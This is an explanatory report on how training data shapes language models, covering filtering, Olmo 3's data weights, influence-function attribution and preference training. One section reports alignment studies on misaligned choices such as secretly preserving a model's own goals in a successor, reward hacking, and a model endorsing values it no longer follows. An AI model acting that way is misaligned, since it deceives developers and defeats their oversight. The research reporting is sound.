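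Results from one kind of model may not apply to another. In protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed with relatively little effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. Another is whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text, in which case even a perfect filter would fail.

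### Text about AI

The web is full of novels about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model that learns to continue such text might behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a word-list filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

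The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either make the successor follow the developer's official goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action, the one its developer would not want. The team wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in the first column of figures but not those in the second.

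| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Choosing at random would score 50, so the model trained on ordinary text chose the better action only slightly more often than chance. Adding stories of misbehaviour made little difference. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even in scenarios that those examples did not cover. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. The good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it.

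The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

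This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a small model answers such questions, but weak evidence about how a large model would behave during long tasks with tools, which the team's models were not capable enough to attempt. The team also could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more extensive version of the method, in which about 10 percent of pretraining documents come with first-person reflections based on a written set of values for the assistant.

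### Why toxic text can help

Removing toxic text can make a model harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, *Safety Pretraining* by Pratyush Maini and colleagues and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by Kenneth Li and colleagues. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

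The experiment on text about AI gave a similar result. Before post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI made the worst choices, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering worked better for biology than for toxicity because it removes knowledge more easily than propensities. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model not trained on them will probably not learn it. But a model can insult someone without any particular fact, so removing toxic text leaves it able to be insulting and gives it fewer examples of what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

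### How easily later training changes behaviour

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well added documents instil a lasting disposition in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. During midtraining, the model read documents about dispatchers who obey a seven-rule charter even when another ship would be cheaper. The team then trained it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice of ship.

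In new cases where profit conflicted with the charter, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values could miss the change.

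The documents also had a limited effect on rules missing from the later examples. When those examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model not trained on documents about the charter.

These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, because their post-training probably contained little that rewarded deception or seeking power. Its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material. Added text may set a model's default behaviour when later training doesn't push it either way, but a few clear examples to the contrary can override that default.

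Other attempts to protect models with added text have failed. A model that learns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent this wider misbehaviour.

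Besides using preference training to reward better answers, developers can filter post-training examples. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a dataset and predict what kinds of misbehaviour training on it would cause. Removing the suspect examples improved most results on a multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

### Protecting people and erasing them

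Leaving a text out of the training data can protect people who never chose to publish it and would be hurt if a model repeated it. It can also exclude the writing of people who wanted to be heard. These cases are easy to confuse because the same words may appear in both kinds of text.

Leaving a hospital letter out of the training data protects the patient and loses very little, since a textbook may describe the same disease. A patient who blogs about the disease under her own name has chosen to publish, and may describe things that the textbook leaves out. A filter that removed only documents not meant for the public would keep her blog, but one that deleted every page linking a name to a diagnosis would remove it. Filters for dangerous biology may also remove ordinary medical articles. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents it reviewed, but the stricter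 filter removed them anyway.

Testimony of abuse is harder to handle because several people may have a claim on one text. Suppose a woman publishes an account of how a relative abused her and her brother as children. She wants people to read it, but her brother may not. Deleting the page would protect his privacy but remove an account she chose to share. Redacting his name might satisfy both of them, unless other details identify him. If the same account came from a leaked police statement, neither of them would have chosen to publish it, and the developer should leave it out. A filter based on a list of sexual terms could delete both versions, along with advice written for survivors. A model trained without such accounts might also be worse at recognising what a user was trying to describe, although the experiments with toxic text are only indirect evidence for this.

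Word lists are especially bad at handling reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted as names for themselves. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which harm detectors misclassified these words when queer speakers used them. In their own audit of sentences from Common Crawl, the word list of sexual terms used to filter C4 flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. Both rates are inflated because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they do not show how much writing about transgender people the list removes overall.

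Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. One of the sentences they would have kept described a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences for which the automated systems gave conflicting results, so the filters would probably do better on ordinary text. The filters also missed a lot. When Stranisci and colleagues ran a separate safety model on sentences that no filter had flagged, about a third of the problems it detected involved privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect.

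Instead of deleting text that contains slurs, a developer can keep it in pretraining and later teach the model not to insult people. The results on toxic text suggest that this may work better than deletion. Doing the same with a hospital letter or a dangerous procedure is much riskier, because the model would still have learned the information and someone might find a way to extract it.

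## Weight: how much each source counts

After removing duplicates and the worst junk, the Olmo 3 team had 9.31 trillion tokens of text for pretraining, but its training mix came to only 5.93 trillion. The team sampled sources at different rates. The mix included one collection of mathematical web pages more than four times and left out most of the ordinary web pages.

### Shares and passes

A data mixture is a list of shares, one for each source, that add up to 1. If source i has a share pᵢ and training uses R tokens, the model reads pᵢR tokens from that source. Dividing by the Nᵢ tokens available gives the number of passes:

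passes = pᵢR / Nᵢ

The table applies this to the figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3, in billions of tokens.

| Source | Available | In the mix | Share | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| FineMath (web pages that teach mathematics) | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.5 |
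| Papers from the arXiv archive | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The number of passes for each source is an average, which can hide large differences between documents in that source. The mix contains at most 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents, so training left out at least two thirds of them and repeated others several times.

A source's share determines how much the source as a whole influences the model, while its number of passes determines how much a single page counts. Academic PDFs have about twice as large a share as program code, but an average line of code counts 3.6 times as much as an average line of a PDF, because training goes through the code three times and leaves out part of the PDFs.

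### Why Wikipedia counts for so little

Wikipedia's share of the training mix was about 70 times as large in OpenAI's GPT-3 as in Olmo 3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that Wikipedia made up about 3 percent of the mix and that training went through it more than three times.

Much of this difference comes from the size of the training runs. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Olmo 3's total, and Wikipedia has not grown twentyfold since. To make Wikipedia 3 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, the team would have had to repeat it 48 times.

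That does not explain why the model was trained on less than one full copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 0.04 percent of the mixture, almost exactly its share of the available text, so its weight was neither raised nor lowered. Ettinger and colleagues argue that valuable but small sources may have little effect in pretraining and are better saved for midtraining. Questions that another model generated about Wikipedia passages make up 3 billion tokens, or 3 percent, of the midtraining data. Olmo 3 was therefore trained on more text based on Wikipedia in midtraining than text from Wikipedia itself in pretraining. The facts Wikipedia's editors compiled may have influenced the model more than the table suggests, though partly through text generated by another model.

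### How developers find the shares

OpenAI's researchers set GPT-3's shares largely by judgement, sampling more often from the sources they considered better. DoReMi, a method that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the shares instead. It first trains a small reference model. While a second small model trains, a program compares the two models' losses on each source and raises the shares of the sources where the second model is furthest behind. The average shares over that run become the mixture for the large model. This method favours sources from which the model can still learn more, and it needs no benchmarks.

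Many later methods instead train a swarm of small proxy models, each on a different blend of sources, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team turned the results into a mixture. For each task, the team fit a formula that predicts a model's result from each source's share of the blend. It then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks that did not repeat any source too often.

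They measure results in bits per byte, which is the amount of information a model would need to reproduce the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. Lower is better. For task i, the formula is

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Σ aᵢⱼpⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ represents the effect of source j on the task. It is lower for more helpful sources, so giving them a larger share reduces the predicted result. No mixture can bring that result below the constant cᵢ. With m sources, the formula needs at least m + 1 proxy models, and Chen and colleagues recommend about three times that number. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, which would require about 75 models.

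The limit on repetition follows from the formula for passes. If the model may read a source at most k times, then

pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

With k = 7, FineMath could fill no more than 4 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, however useful it was.

This limit also affects sources that never reach it. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. They conclude that literature gets a larger share under a tight limit mainly because there isn't enough of the more useful text.

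The formula is only an approximation. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the mixture predicted to do best did worse than one closer to the sources' natural proportions, meaning their shares of the available text. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving too far from those proportions.

### Can such small models be trusted?

Swarms save money only if the small proxy models rank mixtures in the same order as large models. Chen and colleagues tested this by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and measuring the rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was about 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for those with 1 million. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the larger proxies put about six out of seven pairs of mixtures in the right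 order, and the smaller ones about three out of four.

An earlier method, RegMix, recommended proxies with 1 million parameters. Chen and colleagues examined its public code and found that the models had closer to 15 million, a size that also worked well in their own tests. RegMix's good results are therefore not evidence that 1-million-parameter proxies work.

In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li and colleagues are more sceptical of small training runs. They compared small proxy runs with 96 models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Proxies trained on 2 billion tokens had an average rank correlation of only 0.53 with the larger runs. The correlation was 0.85 for mathematics but 0.12 for general language tasks. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, where developers most need to detect small differences, the average fell to 0.20.

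Li and colleagues propose training one model on each dataset, then averaging the models' parameters in proportion to the shares under test. Trying another mixture then requires no further training. With about the same total compute, this raised the average correlation to 0.81, and to 0.59 among the best quarter. The two teams' correlations are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used benchmark scores, which are noisier than the other team's bits per byte. But the weak result for general tasks is a reason to doubt small differences between shares, especially for subjects other than mathematics and code.

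### What a better mixture gains

Chen and colleagues imitated how a corpus changes during development by starting with 24 web topics and updating the collection five times. They added code and academic sources, revised the PDFs, removed one source and divided the PDFs by topic, ending with 64 sources. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The mixture from their main method improved bits per byte by 11.6 percent over mixing the sources in their natural proportions.

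That method saves work by reusing old decisions. Suppose a mixture gives half its tokens to web pages and a quarter each to code and papers, and the team adds a fourth source. The team treats the old mixture as a single source and decides only how to divide the tokens between it and the new one. If the new source gets 60 percent, web pages fall to 20 percent and code and papers to 10 percent each, so the old sources keep the same proportions. Over the five updates, this took 216 proxy runs, 74 percent fewer than the 832 needed to start again each time. Starting again improved the result by 12.2 percent, only slightly more than reuse did.

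Reuse works less well when old and new sources help with the same tasks. For example, adding a large archive of code makes web pages about software development less valuable. When Chen and colleagues also recalculated the share of those pages, the improvement rose to 12.0 percent, using 272 runs.

The 11.6 percent improvement does not mean 11.6 percent more correct answers, and it depends on the size of the planned training run. Chen and colleagues calculated it using repetition limits for a run of 1 trillion tokens. With limits for 6 trillion tokens, close to the actual size of Olmo 3's training run, the improvement was 6.9 percent. A longer run uses up the best sources sooner, so the mixture has to stay closer to natural proportions.

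Some of Olmo 3's shares also reflect the order in which the team worked. The team's own web pages weren't ready when it first set the topic shares, so it used DCLM-Baseline and expected the results to carry over. Later, it held the ratio of web text to code at three to one while choosing among programming languages. These shortcuts were reasonable, but a different order might have produced different weights.

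### Repeating the best pages

The benefit of repetition shrinks with each pass, but slowly at first. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a corpus did almost as much good as the same amount of new text. They fitted a formula for the value of k passes, measured in passes over new text:

value = 1 + r(1 − e^(−(k−1)/r)), with r ≈ 15.4

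By this formula, four passes over the same text count as about 3.7 passes of new data, and seven count as about 6. The 48 passes that would restore Wikipedia's old share count as fewer than 16. The formula is only a rough guide to repeating one source within a larger mix, because the experiments repeated whole corpora.

The Olmo 3 team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. For web pages, it also varied the number of passes according to the score from its quality classifier. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the model reads nothing from the bottom 40 percent of a topic and reads the top 5 percent seven times. The number of passes rises smoothly in between, following the curve

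passes(x) = C(x − 0.4)ᵇ e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x above 0.4

where x is a page's position in the quality ranking, from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the average number of passes for the topic. A program looks for values of C, b and λ that give the topic its intended share without repeating the top tier more than seven times.

Repeating good pages leaves less room for others. Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. The developer could use the top quarter once. If the model instead reads the top 5 percent three times, there is room for only the next 10 percent, and pages ranked between 15 and 25 percent from the top are left out.

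Even so, the repetition seems worthwhile. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, repeating text as often as the full training run would require. Keeping the top 30 percent of pages and using each equally often gave 1.031 bits per byte (lower is better) on general questions and 0.880 on code. The rising curve gave 1.000 and 0.719, and it also beat cut-offs at 5, 10 and 50 percent.

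The curve gives the classifier much more influence than a simple cut-off would, because a page can count seven times, once or not at all, instead of just being kept or dropped. The team had also deleted the copies people made of one another's pages, so most of the repetition left in the web text comes from the classifier's scores rather than from people's copying.

### Changing the tasks changes whose writing counts

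The Olmo 3 procedure produces a different mixture depending on whether the benchmarks favour general questions, mathematics or code. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each mixture, and the table gives the results in bits per byte.

| Mixture | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Chosen for general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
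| Chosen for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Chosen for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Olmo 3's mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture did best on its own tasks. Ettinger and colleagues say Olmo 3's mixture does slightly worse than the specialists because it has to balance several aims. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics mixture has a better average across the three columns. Perhaps building the final mixture in stages also lowered its scores.

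The choice of tasks also affects how sources on the same subject are weighted. Among programming languages, the search favoured Python over Java. This may partly reflect what the tests measure rather than how useful Java code is, because several popular coding benchmarks consist of Python problems. However, Olmo 3's tests also included one set of problems translated into 17 languages.

Even after choosing the tasks, a developer must decide how to combine the scores. Li and colleagues compared a mixture with equal shares of each source to one that people had chosen by rule of thumb. Equal shares scored 59.0 on general tasks, 18.3 on code and 9.6 on mathematics. The hand-chosen mixture scored 58.1, 24.6 and 14.2, so its average was higher, at 32.3 against 29.0. But Li and colleagues ranked each mixture against their 96 reference models on each type of task and averaged the ranks, which put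 equal shares ahead. The models' scores on general tasks were so close together that the hand-chosen mixture ranked 94th and equal shares 9th, though only 0.9 points separated them.

### Could a developer defend these weights?

A developer could defend these weights to the writers by pointing out that every mixture the Olmo 3 team optimised beat natural proportions on all three groups of tasks. Natural proportions aren't neutral either, because they depend on which sites a crawler reached, how many pages each site published and which copies a program deleted. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a published list of tasks at least lets outsiders examine the choice and test another one.

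This defence depends on whether the tasks represent what people need from the model. The 52 tasks that Chen and colleagues used cover mathematics, code and question answering, so a page that helped a model tell good stories might barely affect the results. Ettinger and colleagues partly address this by testing how well their models predict text from WildChat's conversations with real users. These conversations are closer to what people ask for, but they leave out anyone who doesn't use chatbots.

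Aiming too closely at one test can also make a model worse at other things. The Olmo 3 team modelled some midtraining problems on practice questions for a test called MATH. In a short training run, adding about 1.1 billion tokens of these problems and their solutions to web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points but lowered the score on another test, MMLU, by about 2. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking". They noticed it because they were also tracking MMLU, and they would have missed a loss in a skill they weren't measuring.

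Another standard is UniMax, which Hyung Won Chung and colleagues published in 2023. It divides a multilingual training run as equally as possible between languages, up to a limit on repetition. If two languages have 1,000 billion tokens each, a third has 5 billion, and the run uses 300 billion, natural proportions would give the smallest language 0.75 billion tokens. With a limit of four passes over the data, UniMax would give it 20 billion and the others 140 billion each. This is easier to defend to the speakers of a small language, but it could make the model worse for most users, and it doesn't balance the writers within a language. DoReMi, which favors the sources on which a model is furthest behind, has a different weakness, because its results depend on how the developer divides the corpus. It can raise a subject's share separately only if that subject is its own source.

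All of these methods set weights for sources or groups of pages, so none of them can fully justify the weight given to one person's writing. Suppose a teacher writes a clear explanation of long division. If she posts it on her own website and FineMath includes the page, Olmo 3 trains on it about 4.5 times on average. If she adds the same explanation to Wikipedia, the average is 0.68. She might accept that her explanation should count more than a page of adverts, but the benchmark scores don't justify counting the same words more than six times as much on one site as on another. The developer can only answer that testing every page separately would cost too much.

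## Attribution: how many people's work an answer draws on

A developer can train a model on a page seven times and still not know which answers the page affected. Training data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to a particular output. These estimates matter for the source condition because an answer that came from one person's page isn't the product of a shared pool, even if millions of people wrote the rest of the corpus.

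### Giving one document more weight

The most direct test would be to train the model again without the document and compare the answers. Doing that for every document in a large corpus would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from statistics. An influence function estimates from the finished model, without retraining it, how much an answer's probability would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

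The calculation starts with a list, a, that has one number for each parameter: how much a small increase in that parameter would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability. A similar list, d, does the same for the document. If the lists mostly agree, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. The formula then corrects for the rest of the corpus, which holds some parameters in place more firmly than others. A table of numbers, H, records how sharply the overall loss curves as the parameters change, and

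influence = aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). On their scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means it would raise the probability by about a tenth.

For the largest model, H would contain nearly 3 billion trillion numbers. The team therefore used an approximation that treats the model's layers as independent, and left out the parameters that pass information between words. The team also searched millions of passages instead of the whole corpus, and ignored post-training. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change could lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. So the scores estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the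 finished model, which may differ from the effect of retraining it from scratch.

### Facts and methods

In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage scoring above 1. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to nearly 1 would take about 138 passages with a score of 0.1 each, if their effects simply added up. In a smaller model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the answer. The search was so large that this 1 percent still amounted to tens of thousands of passages.

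Famous quotations were an exception, because the top 100 passages all contained nearly identical text. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the highest-scoring passage was a review of a different novel that quoted the line, so the score went to the reviewer rather than to Tolstoy or his translator. The score was only 0.009, perhaps because the line is so common that one more copy makes little difference.

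In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They ranked 5 million passages by their influence on two models' answers. For the factual questions, the 500 most influential passages included the answer 55 percent of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent with a 35-billion-parameter one. For the mathematics questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero.

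Some of the missing answers were in the sample but outside the top 500 passages, where the team found worked steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions. The influential passages tended to show the method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included a passage explaining the calculation in mathematics or code. Passages that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others. This is good evidence that the models learned a procedure from many worked examples.

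Individual passages had less influence on reasoning than on facts. In the larger model, however, the top passages accounted for a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, so it is too simple to say that facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear repeatedly in training for a model to memorise it. They acknowledge that a few rare passages outside their sample might matter most for reasoning, though they think this unlikely.

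### How far to trust the scores

Ruis and colleagues tested their scores by removing high-scoring examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters does not always change its behaviour.

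In a more controlled experiment, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a simpler search that ranks documents by the words they share with the answer beats methods like influence functions on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The older results are therefore reasonable evidence of broad patterns but a poor basis for deciding how much to pay one writer.

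Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 pages state the same fact, and a model trained on any 999 of them would still learn it. Removing one page changes nothing, so each page scores zero, although together they supplied the whole fact. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging each page's contribution over every order in which the pages could be added. Each of the 1,000 pages then gets a thousandth of the credit. But estimating Shapley values normally means training on many different subsets of the data, which Grosse and colleagues note requires too much computation for large models.

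### Finding the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses less computation by searching a model's training data for the exact words of its answers. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a predecessor of Olmo 3. It uses a suffix array to find the longest matching stretches, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed pages containing the same words.

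Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned a fact about the Space Needle from hundreds of pages that phrase it differently, then stated it in ordinary words that someone else had also used. In another example, the model's calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten also appeared in the post-training data. The model might have memorised the calculation or applied the formula, and the match doesn't show which.

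A missing match is also weak evidence that an answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace struggled to identify the source of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. Matching also misses translated sources, and Ruis and colleagues often found answers to English questions in influential passages in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

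*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgements and found little copied text. About 86 percent of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and 1 percent in its decisions. The share in decisions may be low partly because a decision can be a single word.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven in-copyright books, produced 10 percent or less, and these models are no longer current. Still, the result shows that a commercial model can contain one author's book nearly intact. A phrase might match the book by coincidence, but a whole chapter would not, so an output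 that repeats the book at such length draws on that author's work rather than on many people's.

### Text that models write

Models now write some of the text that other models train on, so their abilities might seem to depend less on people. To measure what such text contributes, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a language model rephrase Common Crawl pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines taken from Common Crawl.

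With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30 percent. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web pages, and textbook chapters alone gave a notably higher loss. A 70-billion-parameter model did not produce better training text than an 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests rephrasing helped mainly by improving the form of the pages rather than by adding facts a larger model knew.

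In the mixture that worked best, people had written about two thirds of the tokens, and most of the rest rephrased human writing. The textbooks draw less directly on people's work, because only their topics came from web pages and a model wrote the explanations, though that model had also learned from people's writing. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English text, so their results are weaker evidence on whether synthetic text improves reasoning. They also trained on model-written text only once and did not test the degradation that can follow when developers repeat the process.

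When a model rephrases a page for training, it becomes much harder to credit the original writer. An influence function would score the rewritten page instead of the original, and a search for exact words might find only the model's version. A developer could record the source of each rewritten page, but a textbook chapter that a model writes from a few keywords has no single source to record.

Procedural data comes closer to doing without writers, because algorithms designed by people generate it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that certain kinds improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on such data first made later training on language, code and mathematics more effective. But the models trained on ordinary text afterwards, so this is evidence that procedural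 data can supplement people's writing, not that it can replace it.

### Answers that a program marks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a stronger challenge to the source condition, because it can reward solutions that nobody wrote.

This training still needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

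1 − (1 − p)⁸

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 8 percent. At p = 0 it is zero. Eight failures give the model nothing to learn from, so it could learn to solve that problem only by improving on others first. Much of the model's initial ability comes from people's writing, and so do many of the problems. If a model writes the problems too, the direct human contribution shrinks to the checking program and that initial ability.

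Counting tokens does not show how much of the result is human. All the post-training data in OLMoTrace's index, including reinforcement learning tasks, comes to 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04 percent of the total. But a small amount of training can greatly change a model's abilities, and solutions that the model generates and then discards may never enter a published dataset.

There is also no natural way to divide the credit. Suppose a model solves no problems without pretraining, 20 percent with pretraining alone and 80 percent after reinforcement learning. Removing reinforcement learning would lower the score by 60 points and removing pretraining would lower it by 80, which adds up to more than the model's whole score. The Shapley value, one standard of fair division, would give 50 points to pretraining and 30 to reinforcement learning. That doesn't mean people supplied exactly five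 eighths of the ability, since they also contributed to reinforcement learning.

### A common fact, a rare fact, a proof and a joke

Grosse and colleagues asked their models to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". For simple facts like this, the 100 highest-scoring passages often contained the necessary information. The passage they displayed for the largest model had a score of 0.055, so another copy in the training data would raise the answer's probability by about 6 percent. Almost any writer could withdraw a page without affecting the answer. However, many of these writers were repeating what economists and statistical agencies had published, so the knowledge may have come from far fewer people than the wording did.

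A rare fact can depend on a handful of pages. Ruis and colleagues, for example, asked the larger model what year the Beinecke Library opened. Someone who wrote a page about the library has a much stronger claim to that answer than someone who wrote about inflation has to an answer about inflation, but a search of only part of the corpus could easily miss the library page. The fact might also be too rare for the model to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues used a 5.6-billion-token corpus in which the two names in a test fact appeared together more than ten times for only 601 of 7,731 facts. The model trained on it answered 3.6 percent of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They also cite research in which models recalled facts whose two names never appeared together, apparently by guessing from related facts, so even a correct answer may have no single source.

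Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it much as it reproduces a quotation. A proof of a new statement has no such source. If the results for slopes carry over, it would draw on methods from many worked examples, but finding a slope is far easier than proving a theorem. Reinforcement learning might also contribute a step that nobody had written. Mathematicians usually credit the person who proved a theorem they rely on, but not everyone whose exercises taught them how to write proofs. By that standard, a new proof might formally credit three or four people and still depend on the work of thousands.

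The joke in Grosse and colleagues' study came from an AI assistant that a user had asked for false answers. It said that the prime minister of Canada was Justin Bieber, who had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model they analysed, the influential passages mostly shared words with the joke, such as "Nickelback". For the largest, the top 50 passages included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. In one, the villages of a Scottish island negotiated their own trade deals after Brexit, including one to swap peat for North Korean kimchi. That passage scored 0.096, so the joke would probably have been much the same without it, but a model trained without any satire might not have made the joke.

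## Preference: how comparisons between answers change a model

A model that learns to predict text also learns common misconceptions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer wants the model to recognise a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it half the time. Preference training changes which of its possible answers a model gives.

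### From choices to scores

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already trained on examples of good answers. It then has four steps:

1. The starting model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters read the answers and choose the better one, or rank them all.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

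In the third step, the reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

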